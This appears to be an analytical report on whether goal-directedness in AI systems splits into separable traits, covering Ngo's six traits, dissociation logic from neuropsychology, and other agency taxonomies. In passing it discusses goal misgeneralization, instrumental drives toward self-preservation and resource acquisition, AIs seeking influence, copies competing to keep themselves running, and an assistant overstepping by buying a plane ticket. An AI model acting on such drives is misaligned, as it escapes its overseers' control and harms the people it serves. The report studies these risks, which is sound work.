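# Splitting goal-directedness into separate traits

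## What goal-directedness is, and what it means to split it

A system is goal-directed if it acts to bring about some outcome, or satisfy some aim, of its own. People are goal-directed, many animals appear to be, and several well-known arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence depend on whether AI systems will be too. Most discussion treats goal-directedness as a single property that comes in degrees. The alternative is to split it into traits and describe a system by how much of each it has. Such traits include planning (considering many possible sequences of actions before acting), coherence (the degree to which a system's parts, and its behavior at different times, serve the same goal) and flexibility (changing the means when circumstances change).

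A chess program and a foraging rat suggest why someone might split goal-directedness into separate traits. Before each move, the program works through long sequences of moves and replies, scores the positions at the end of them, and picks the move with the best prospects. But nothing off the board affects its choice.

The rat is nearly the reverse of the chess program. In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, rats left a nest to fetch food, and when nothing threatened them they reliably chose chocolate pellets over standard ones. When the researchers made a robot predator surge forward each time a rat approached the chocolate, the rats shifted towards the standard pellets, which were safer. This doesn't take much planning. In a similar task, from *'Fearful-place' coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network*, the food was 125 cm from the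 nest. But the rat is trading off food, taste and safety, and it changes what it does when the danger changes. It is hard to say whether the rat or the chess program is more goal-directed, and learning more facts about either might not help.

### Goals, agents and design objectives

A goal, as used here, is an outcome or aim that figures in a system's own choice of what to do. The system pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as means to other goals. Final goals can be very odd. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. A final goal can also be a rule of conduct instead of an outcome, such as never telling a lie.

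The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent, very generally, as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard view in philosophy, which comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, acting requires doing something intentionally. Someone who turns on the light and so alerts a burglar has acted, because turning on the light was intentional, even if alerting the burglar was not. For now, this report uses "agent" more loosely, counting both the rat and the chess program as agents and leaving open how goal-directed they are.

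In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "design objective" for what a system was made to do well at, whether by people or by a process such as evolution. The system's own goals need not match it. Insects evolved instincts that keep a complicated society going, without understanding what those instincts achieve. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

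Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same gap in a small neural network. They trained it on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges obstacles on the way to a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the network ignore it much less often. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to find them anywhere.

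So getting the coin was the design objective. It is less clear whether "reach the right-hand end" was the network's own goal. Langosco and colleagues offer a behavioural test that compares two probabilities of τ, the path a system takes through its environment. The first, p_agent(τ), is the probability of τ if the system is optimising some reward function, averaged over the reward functions it might have. The second, p_device(τ), is the probability of τ if the system is an unoptimised device following some fixed policy, averaged over the policies it might follow. If p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average, the system is acting in a goal-directed way. If it also earns little reward, it is pursuing the wrong goal.

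The researchers explicitly computed the two quantities only in a much simpler grid world, and both depend on which reward functions and devices one considers likely beforehand. Ngo argues that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function, so finding out a system's goals means looking at how it thinks. A network that has only learnt to run right may have no goal by that standard.

The last definition is instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two such means are staying in existence and acquiring resources. The sand-counter need not value its own survival, for example, but it has a reason to keep running because the count stops if someone switches it off before it finishes. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes the position as being humble about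 what a superintelligent AI would want, but less humble about how it would try to get it.

More computing power would also help the chess program win, but the program does not try to get any, because it compares only chess moves.

### Why one word is not enough

Arguments that AI systems will seek power often rely on instrumental convergence, and they assume a particular kind of agent. According to Ngo, the agent's final goals must be large enough in scale for survival and resources to serve them, and the agent must identify those means and pursue them even when that leads to extreme outcomes. The sand-counter meets these conditions by definition, the chess program doesn't meet them, and the rat barely does.

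Calling something an agent doesn't settle any of this, because the word has so many meanings that two people could agree on every fact about a chess program and still disagree about whether it is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an account of "minimal agency", by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent is a unified entity, distinguishable from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal. Bacteria qualify, but existing artificial systems don't, because the account also requires a metabolism that maintains the organism. Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, so his view presents no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Donald Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the relevant attitudes, which excludes both bacteria and chess programs. Harry Frankfurt reserved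 personhood for agents who reflect on their own motives and care which of them they act on.

Ngo responds by listing six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. The list is more useful than the single word "goal-directedness" only if the traits are separable, and "separable" can mean several things.

### Four senses of "separable"

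In rising order of strength, two traits may be separable in that:

- they differ in concept, so that one can coherently describe a system with one and without the other;
- someone has found one without the other, which is a dissociation;
- someone has found each without the other, which is a double dissociation;
- they vary independently across a population, so that a member's standing on one is no guide to its standing on the other.

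Traits are easy to distinguish in concept. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" draws this kind of distinction. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He describes intelligence and goals as axes along which *possible* agents can vary, and adds in a note that the combinations need not be easy to build. The thesis does not predict which combinations will appear in a sample of actual agents.

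Height and weight are separable in every sense except independence, which shows how much the senses can differ. They are different concepts, and some tall people weigh little while some short people weigh a lot. But height and weight are strongly correlated among adults, so knowing a stranger's height helps in guessing their weight.

A similar pattern turns up in patients with brain damage. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) compared how well 157 patients, nearly all with damage to the left side of the brain, could name nouns and verbs. The two scores correlated at +.84, so one accounts for about 70% of the variation in the other. Still, 14 patients scored above the mean on one measure and below it on the other, and also fell outside an ellipse drawn around the most typical half of the score combinations. Eight of them were better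 with nouns and six with verbs.

These 14 cases are weak evidence that the brain handles nouns and verbs separately, because any imperfect correlation produces scattered cases in both directions. If two normally distributed scores correlate at +.84, about 18% of people will land on opposite sides of the two means, and half of those will lie outside the ellipse by construction. For 157 patients, that comes to about 14. Bates and colleagues themselves say that it takes outside evidence, such as the site of the damage, to show which dissociations are meaningful.

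They also insist that the choice of population matters. Healthy adults score so close to perfect on these naming tests that correlations between their scores would be nearly meaningless. This is a problem for goal-directedness, because it is far from obvious which population of agents to sample. Two traits might occur together in mammals but separately in software, and show no stable relation in a sample that mixes the two.

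### What a dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about what follows when one ability fails and another survives, and the argument applies fairly directly to traits of agents. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), the philosopher Martin Davies traces it to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who saw in 1955 that a dissociation in one direction may occur simply because one task is harder and so fails first.

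A system may pass a test of flexibility and fail a test of planning only because the planning test is harder. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show how this can happen. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% didn't affect its ability to run a simpler one. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, but this would not show that rats have a separate faculty for each.

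Finding the reverse case makes this explanation much harder to defend. After surgery on both sides of his brain, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. On its own, his case fitted the leading model of the 1960s, in which everything passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. On that model, HM had lost only the later stage. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When this pattern was first suggested, Shallice thought it was theoretically impossible. If long-term memory needed everything that short-term memory needs and more, KF's learning should have been impaired too. His case moved the field towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

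Even so, a double dissociation is weaker evidence for separate capacities than it looks. Bates and colleagues describe two imaginary patients, one who has lost 25% of a single capacity, such as attention, and one who has lost 70% of it. On task A, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On task C, it barely changes until about 30% of the capacity is lost, and then it collapses. So the mildly injured patient does better on C than on A, and the severely injured patient does the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, even though the patients differ only in how much of one capacity they have lost.

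Comparing the patients with each other on each task gets rid of that particular trap. If one capacity serves both tasks, and having more of it never makes performance worse, then whoever has more of it will do at least as well on both. So if the first patient beats the second on one task and loses to him on the other, a single capacity cannot be the whole story. (The differences have to be real ones, of course. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, in *Wanted*, complain that researchers had worried a great deal about what to infer from dissociations and rather little about how to decide that they had one.)

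Several explanations remain possible even under this stricter comparison. The two tasks might share most of their machinery and differ in one small part. Or both might use the same two components, with one relying more on the first and the other more on the second. There may also be no separate components, as in Shallice's own example. One patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and is blind at 15, and another has the opposite gap, but it makes little sense to say that separate systems handle the two positions. Kadlec and van Rooij point to a more demanding pattern, the "reversed association" of Dunn and Kirsner, in which scores on two tasks rise together over some conditions and move in opposite directions over others. This pattern logically implies at least two processes but doesn't identify them. Davies concludes that double dissociations are ordinary evidence, which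 can shift the balance between theories but cannot prove one.

The reasoning also depends on the compared systems sharing an architecture, which holds well enough for patients but not for the rat and the chess program. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people have the same mental architecture and that an injury removes parts of it without adding new ones, so HM and KF can count as evidence about the same system. The chess program plans deeply with a single narrow aim, while the rat plans shallowly with many needs. This shows that deep planning and broad concern can each occur without the other in some agent, but not that planning and breadth of concern are separate parts of a rat, or that a given method of training AI systems could produce one without the other.

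### Components, conditions and symptoms

There is a further ambiguity in any list of traits, which is what the list is supposed to be a list of.

A list of traits may name components that together make up goal-directedness, as strength, speed and stamina make up athletic ability. Someone short of one can still be a different sort of athlete. The list may instead give necessary conditions, all of which must be met. Barandiaran and colleagues define minimal agency this way, and under their definition an artificial system with no metabolism is not an agent, however cleverly it behaves. Meeting the necessary conditions may not be sufficient. Langosco and colleagues give two for a network to pursue the wrong goal competently. Its training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy for the intended goal must match it in training but diverge from it later. They stress that a network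 can meet both conditions and still learn the right goal.

Or it may be a list of symptoms, which tend to appear together and help an observer recognise the thing but are not what it consists of. Fever and a rash, for example, are symptoms of measles. Davies similarly describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's notion of a mental module as a cluster of properties that tend to go together and may apply to varying degrees.

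Suppose that a capable AI system makes no long plans. If planning is a necessary condition for goal-directedness, the system is not goal-directed, whatever else it can do. If planning is a component, the system is goal-directed in some respects but lacking in this one, and one has to ask which respects matter for the purpose at hand. If planning is a symptom, its absence is evidence against goal-directedness that other evidence could outweigh. Components need not occur together, but symptoms should, because they have a common cause. If the symptoms on a list don't occur together, the list is a bad one.

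Ngo calls his six traits a good starting point, but neither precise nor complete. He says that each is a spectrum and that there are many ways to be less than maximally agentic, which suggests that the traits are components of agency. But he also writes that agency "requires a combination of different abilities", which sounds more like a list of conditions.

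## Ngo's six traits

Ngo wrote *AGI safety from first principles* to make the most compelling case he could that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind, might threaten humanity's existence. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments, because the early ones were less relevant to modern machine learning and the recent ones were scattered and brief. When a reader later asked what had prompted his treatment of agency, he answered that he had mostly wanted a better definition of it, one that could describe a highly agentic system without large-scale goals. (He uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" more or less interchangeably.)

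### Why the existing definitions didn't satisfy him

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Ngo accepts the theorem but thinks it rules out almost nothing. Any system, even a stone, perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history in which it does exactly what it did and 0 to every other history. We therefore learn little about how a powerful AI will behave from the prediction that it will maximise some utility function.

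Researchers who read Ngo's draft disagreed about this, and he later published their comments in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. Buck Shlegeris at first disagreed with Ngo and then changed his mind. Jaan Tallinn held out longer and gave an example of two programs. One mines bitcoin by adding a number to its input, scrambling the result with a standard function, and trying again if the output is above a threshold. The other just scrambles its input for ten rounds and stops. The miner is obviously optimising something, but it would be silly to say that the other program wants to stop after ten rounds. Rohin Shah agreed that the two programs differ, but asked why anyone should expect AGI to resemble the miner, since the theorem gives no reason to. Ngo wanted to drop the phrase "utility function" altogether, because people apply it both to agents with no coherent goals and to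 the chess computer Deep Blue, which explicitly scored its options.

Dennett's intentional stance, which means attributing beliefs and desires to a system whenever that helps predict its behavior, has a different problem. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that the stance only works for someone who already knows roughly which goals the system is likely to have. People know this about each other, but it is unclear how much of that knowledge carries over to a neural network with a trillion parameters. One commenter thought this too pessimistic, because goals have a special structure (they can be stated briefly, for example), which leaves fewer candidates. The commenter also noted that Ngo's argument seemed inconsistent with his guess that the goals of AIs will resemble high-level human thought, since Dennett's method should then work on them fairly well.

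Ngo also objects that neither approach accounts for bounded rationality, where a system tries to achieve something without taking the best actions to do so. It's hard to tell from a bad chess player's moves alone whether the player is trying to win and failing or trying to lose. Ngo concludes that a definition of agency has to be "cognitive" (about how the system thinks) rather than "behavioural".

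Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already proposed a cognitive definition, in which a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call an optimiser that is itself the product of training a "mesa-optimiser". Ngo calls the definition a promising start, but he doubts that "explicitly represents" is clear enough, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. The definition also puts gradient descent, the procedure that improves a neural network by small local adjustments, in the same class as a person planning a career.

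Adam Gleave had a more basic worry about cognitive definitions. For any system that searches, one could in principle build a gigantic look-up table with the same outputs. The table would be just as dangerous as the original, but it wouldn't count as an optimiser under such a definition. Ngo replied that look-up tables are such extreme cases that they mislead intuition, and that behavioural tests need hypotheses about cognition anyway. If a system stops pursuing the intended goal in a new environment, someone still has to work out whether it has another goal, lacks the skill, or was given a badly chosen test. Ngo seems right to me about diagnosis, but Gleave's rejoinder is also hard to dismiss. He didn't know how he would infer that humans are optimising, except from their behaviour.

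In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find technical and conceptual problems both with estimating goal-directedness from behaviour and with probing for goals in a model's internal states. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, choosing a cognitive definition doesn't make it any easier to detect.

### The six traits

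Ngo tries to improve on these definitions by being more specific about the thinking involved. Just as being intelligent involves a range of abilities, he suggests, being goal-directed involves some additional ones. In *AGI safety from first principles* he words them roughly as follows:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is "a part of the world" and that its behaviour affects the world.
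- Planning: it considers "a wide range of possible sequences of behaviours", which he calls plans, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by how good their outcomes would be.
- Scale: what it chooses is "sensitive" to effects that are far away or a long time off.
- Coherence: the whole system is "internally unified" behind carrying out the one plan that it rates highest.
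- Flexibility: it can adapt its plans as circumstances change, instead of continuing the same patterns of behaviour.

Ngo admits that the list is imprecise and incomplete, but he thinks it is "the right type of way to analyse agency". Each trait is a spectrum, so an AI could score very high on some and very low on others.

Ngo's phrase about agency requiring "a combination of different abilities" left it unclear whether a system must have all six traits. He clarified in the comment thread that a system counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of them, and that lacking one counts against goal-directedness without ruling it out. The threshold is rough, since Ngo doesn't say how many traits make "most" or whether some count for more.

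The traits are also less independent than a list of six suggests, because four of them are defined in terms of plans. Consequentialism is about how the system chooses a plan, scale is about which of the plan's effects matter, coherence is about whether the whole system carries it out, and flexibility is about whether the system revises it. These traits would not apply to a system that considered no plans, though they require only a little planning, since a plan can be very short. The definitions therefore exclude some profiles, such as high coherence with no planning, so no experiment on animals or AI systems could find them.

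### What a system lacking each trait would look like

Ngo's example of a system without self-awareness is an AGI that learns from abstract, third-person data. It might build a very sophisticated model of the world that doesn't include itself or its outputs. He thinks a sufficiently advanced language model or physics model might be like this.

Ngo separates the ability to plan from its use. He says highly intelligent agents will by default be able to make extensive plans, but like humans they may not always do so. Their training might also restrict the plans they consider. For example, a question-answering system might only ever consider solving one subproblem after another. "Myopic" training also attempts such a restriction, by trying to produce agents that disregard the longer-term results of their actions. A commenter replied that an agent with a restricted menu of actions could still be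 goal-directed, and that the restriction mainly makes a deceptive plan harder to carry out. Ngo answered that people often do only what they have seen others do, and he thinks this definitely makes them less goal-directed.

Consequentialism here describes an agent's preferences, not a moral theory. Ngo thinks it is natural to expect this trait in agents whose training reward depends on the state of the world. He says humans partly lack it, because they often follow rules about what they may do, or about what kinds of reasoning they endorse, regardless of the outcome.

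An agent low on scale cares only about small events and may ignore the long-term effects of its actions. Training always takes place in small environments, so large-scale goals would have to arise by generalisation.

Humans lack coherence when their goals change a lot over time or when they have internal conflicts, such as between a quick, automatic impulse and a deliberate aim. Ngo acknowledges that these conflicts may be an accident of human evolution. He can't rule out that a single AGI would develop semi-independent parts with similar problems, but he thinks coherence applies most naturally to groups.

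Inflexible agents might arise where one initial plan is usually good enough, or where planning takes time away from acting. Ngo says such an agent might be "sphexish", after the *Sphex* wasp, which is reputed to restart its routine whenever someone disturbs it. In his other example, many AIs contribute to a plan and one AI carries it out. That AI might execute the plan well but be unable to rethink it.

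Most of these cases are hypothetical, and the human ones are matters of degree. They support only the weakest of the four senses of "separable", a difference in concept. They can't replace a survey of actual agents, and Ngo doesn't present them as one.

### Profiles of some familiar systems

Ngo also briefly applies the list to whole systems. The table below profiles each system. Entries in italics are inferences from his definitions, and the rest follow his remarks.

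| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | probably none | probably none | probably none | probably none | probably none | probably none |
| GPS navigator | *none* | *slight: routes only* | limited | *slight: one journey* | *unclear* | *slight: reroutes* |
| Question-answering system | *can be absent* | can be absent | can be absent | *can be small* | *unclear* | *unclear* |
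| Most animals | some | *mostly short plans* | some | *mostly nearby effects* | some | *varies widely* |
| Humans | high | high, but not always used | partial | varies, up to millennia or longer | partial | *high* |
| AGI as traditionally conceived | high | high | high | high | high | high |

Ngo supplies 23 of the 36 entries, but 12 of those are for the calculator, which probably has none of the traits, and the traditional AGI, which has all of them. A single scale of goal-directedness would describe these two systems as well as six separate traits do. The case for separate traits therefore depends on the four systems in between, where 13 of the 24 entries are inferences.

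The GPS navigator shows how hard it can be to score a system on each trait. Ngo counts it as consequentialist to a limited extent because it routes people around congested roads, and says that it perhaps has some of the other traits, but only slightly. Rerouting could equally be evidence of flexibility, so one piece of behaviour may count towards two traits. Coherence is also hard to score, because neither a navigator nor a calculator has any internal conflict. If coherence were just the absence of such conflict, both would score near the top. Ngo's low marks make sense only if coherence means that a system is united despite having enough parts and options to be divided.

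A profile also leaves out what the goals are. Ngo points out that an AI with all six traits might never seek influence if its goal were to remain subordinate to humans.

### Groups as agents

The definitions don't require the traits to belong to a single neural network, and Ngo thinks they can apply to a group of AIs. A group's goal-directedness depends on how its members interact, so it may not follow in any simple way from how goal-directed the members are.

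If developers train the members of a group of AIs mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be a goal-directed agent, even if no member is highly agentic. But Ngo sees good reasons to expect some competition in training, which would make the group less coherent. Competition could also make the members more likely to seek short-term influence, because each would have learned to use influence to beat the others. He compares this with humanity, which took over the world over millennia without a unified plan, as many individuals each tried to expand their influence a little.

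Members might also have no experience of each other, in which case cooperation would depend on how well their existing skills generalise. Ngo finds this hard to imagine because human brains are so well adapted to groups. AIs could build trust in some unusual ways, such as sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect, but they would find it harder to prove their sincerity by putting themselves in physical danger, as people sometimes do.

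Specialisation also matters. Copies of one agent should understand each other very well and largely share goals, so it might be possible to predict how the group will behave by examining the original. (This depends on the goal, since copies that each want above all to keep *themselves* running will be in conflict if there is only enough hardware for one.) In a group of specialists, one member might plan, another act and another watch for changes, making the group much more agentic than any of its members. Ngo suggests that specialisation might make it easier to deploy subsets of the group safely. He doesn't develop the idea, but a list of traits is clearly more useful here than a single score, because it gives some idea of what each member adds.

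In comments on the draft, Daniel Kokotajlo used the European conquest of the Americas as a test case. He argued that the conquerors had the power and cared so little about the local people that even small gains were enough to motivate them, although they had neither insatiable appetites nor astronomically valuable aims. Ngo was inclined to model the Europeans as one agent with the large-scale goal of conquering territory. He noticed that this model fails when Europeans fight each other, but thought that even a low level of collective agency was enough to explain the danger. Tallinn expected a lot of pushback against treating a historical civilisation as an agent, and pointed to causes that involve no agency, such as smallpox. Kokotajlo thought disease mattered less than technology and organisation. Tallinn accepted that Europeans had conquered many other places without the help of disease,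 but this doesn't establish that "the Europeans" had a goal.

### Objections to the list

A commenter on *AGI safety from first principles* objected that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together are just "an optimizer in disguise". A system with all three knows that it is part of the world, makes plans and ranks them by some objective, but the objective is what Ngo found obscure in Hubinger's definition. Ngo replied that his version requires the system to represent the value of its choices, not the objective function itself, and admitted that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. The commenter preferred Hubinger's definition in one respect, because its difficulty is explicit.

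I think the commenter is right that the difficulty remains, but separating the traits still helps. Gradient descent, which Ngo complained of having to class with human planners, scores very low on planning because it takes one local step at a time. A system that is strong on two of the three traits and weak on the third can also be described that way, whereas Hubinger's definition would give only a yes or a no.

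The same commenter asked what it means for a choice to be "sensitive" to distant effects. It could mean favouring long-term plans, refusing to discount the future, or caring equally about near and far. Ngo said he meant only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes *sometimes* lead to different choices now. This standard is very easy to meet. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a year gives an outcome 50 years away about 0.5% of the weight of the same outcome today, but that outcome would still change its choice if the distant stakes were more than about 200 times the immediate ones. The commenter concluded that sensitivity must come in degrees, since a system that bases one choice on long-term outcomes is very different from one that focuses on them.

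Ngo conceded more on coherence. The commenter agreed that an agent whose goals never change would be very dangerous, but saw no reason why a goal-directed agent must keep one goal for ever. Ngo accepted this but said the agent must keep its goal for "more than a few minutes", with the whole system working towards it. The commenter was satisfied with "long enough". That could mean anything between a few minutes and for ever, and presumably depends on how long the goal takes to achieve.

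Another reader thought Ngo had understated how far humans are from consequentialism. Besides following rules, people act from habit or instinct, imitate others, or do things because they are rewarding in themselves. Someone replied by suggesting that people do these things because they are not always optimising, and asked whether consequentialism requires self-awareness and planning. As Ngo words it, consequentialism requires some planning, because it consists in choosing among plans. It is less clear that it requires self-awareness, since a program could rank moves by their results without representing itself.

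Another objection was that the list omits emotion, even though the only agents known to have evolved feel pain, pleasure and concern for others. This would be a serious gap in an account of how animals came to have goals, but it matters less in a list of what goal-directed systems do, unless feelings turn out to be necessary for doing those things.

Another objection concerns how to distinguish an agent's traits from its goals. Suppose two systems are trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. One thinks about the proof, while the other seizes power and turns the galaxy into a supercomputer to find it. Ngo would say that the first has learned the goal of solving the problem by thinking, and the second the goal of solving it by any means possible. The commenter would say that both have the same goal and the second has more agency. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad term, because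 it describes how an agent thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself. His example was someone who wants to put a cup on a table but would give up if that required world peace.

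## Other lists of the components of agency

Ngo's six traits all describe how a system thinks. Many other lists of the components of agency also cover the system's circumstances, such as whether a person checks what it does. Most of these lists were written for practical purposes, such as building software, anticipating harms or writing rules.

### What the lists contain

Computer scientists were arguing about what an agent is long before chatbots. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term, which people use so loosely that it only causes confusion. For their survey of the field they set out a "weak notion of agency", which they considered fairly uncontentious. An agent in this sense is a computer system with four properties:

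- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some communication language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, instead of only responding to events.

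In one of their imagined examples, a personal assistant program learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts looking into travel without being asked.

The weak notion is a set of conditions, whereas most later lists deal in degrees. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted researchers to anticipate harms from machine learning, and to stop assuming that developers fully control what their systems do. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

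- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

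Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows the references and writes the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would look through the related work itself. The user would neither need nor be able to specify which papers were relevant.

Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a white paper from the AI company OpenAI, wanted developers, businesses and users to agree on who should take which precautions. They define "agenticness" as the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. Its four components are:

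- Goal complexity: how hard the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve.
- Environmental complexity: how complex the settings are in which it can succeed. A program that plays any board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability: how well it reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances.
- Independent execution: how far it can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention.

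Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from the generality of a system's capabilities, although the "range of goals" in their first component sounds a lot like generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explicitly count generality as a component. They compared seven computer science definitions of an agent and extracted four properties for regulators to track, each with levels from 0 to 5.

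Their autonomy scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge) dictates, to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people. Goal complexity rises from pursuing one goal fairly directly, through balancing and sequencing many subgoals, to generating goals of its own. Generality rises from a single task to everything that humans can do cognitively. They then gave four actual systems a profile:

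| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets only a 2 for goal complexity, because it pursues the single goal of winning. It would presumably do much better on a list that included planning, since winning at Go takes long sequences of moves.

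In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung asks which AI systems are agents and answers with an "agency profile" of five traits: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. More speculatively, Dung suggests that the profile may help to explain when AI systems would seek power, and whether agency contributes to moral status. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) applies this approach to healthcare, where envisaged systems differ in how autonomous and goal-directed they are. Some would be supportive tools, much like existing decision-support software. The paper also notes that some authors credit AI with acting for reasons without claiming that it has beliefs and desires, which makes acting for reasons a much easier condition to meet.

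Chan and colleagues, like Dung, treat goal-directedness as only one component of agency, so they are splitting something broader than Ngo is. By their standards, a strongly goal-directed system could have little agency because it can't do much. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, divides goal-directed behaviour itself into intentionality, goal complexity, goal execution, resilience and adaptation.

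Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three conditions for counting as an agent. A system must measurably change its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment. A system that meets all three then receives a level on each of five scales, including autonomy and "temporal coherence". These conditions exclude basic chatbots, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile ChatGPT-3.5 as they do other systems.

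Two proposals aim to measure agency as well as describe it. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, scores self-directed behaviour on seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, criticise AI researchers for keeping only the weak notion of agency and concentrating on autonomy and goal-directedness. They propose three criteria from the philosophy of action. An agent's actions should be intentional (grounded in its beliefs and desires), rational (following from its understanding of the world) and explainable (traceable by an observer to those internal states).

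### System, deployment and instructions

One way to sort all these items is by what someone would have to change to alter the score. Making a model plan further ahead would normally mean retraining it, so planning is a property of the system. Directness of impact depends on whether a person stands between the system's outputs and the world, so it is a property of the deployment. Underspecification, judging by its name, depends on how detailed the request is, so it is a property of the instructions.

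In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user outside Japan tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let the assistant spend money or, one might add, told it to shop locally.

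The table sorts the items by what would change the score. The sorting is inferred from the definitions, and "partly" marks items that could also go in another column.

| List | Made for | System | Deployment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | surveying agent software | reactivity, pro-activeness, social ability | autonomy (partly) | none |
| Chan and colleagues | anticipating harms | goal-directedness, long-term planning | directness of impact | underspecification (partly) |
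| Shavit and colleagues | allocating responsibility | adaptability, environmental complexity (partly) | independent execution (partly) | goal complexity (partly) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | governance | goal complexity, generality | efficacy, autonomy (partly) | none |
| Dung | deciding which AI systems are agents | goal-directedness, long-term planning, acting for reasons | direct impact (partly), autonomy (partly) | none |
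| Presgraves | measuring self-directed behaviour | self-awareness, creative agency, social agency, cognitive autonomy (partly) | temporal persistence (partly), environmental agency (partly) | goal formation (partly) |
| Wilson and colleagues | inspecting agency in a model | intentionality, rationality, explainability | none | none |

Underspecification is hard to place because its name describes a vague request, but its definition describes an ability to cope with one. A capable model has this ability even when it is given a detailed checklist, and a weak model lacks it even when it is given a one-line request.

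Autonomy has a similar problem, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale mixes rules for the principal with abilities of the system. At level 2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time, while at level 3 the system can perform most tasks independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a matter of deployment, which developers calibrate to the intended use. Chan and colleagues don't count autonomy as agency. Their example is the factory robot, which may run for long periods without an operator but affects only the product it is making.

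These lists have two gaps compared with Ngo's traits. Only the "rationality" of Wilson and colleagues comes close to consequentialism, and nothing in the table corresponds to scale. Efficacy differs from scale because it concerns how much a system can affect, whereas scale concerns which effects influence the system's choices. For example, a program that runs a power grid could affect millions of people while responding only to voltage.

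### Changing the score without changing the model

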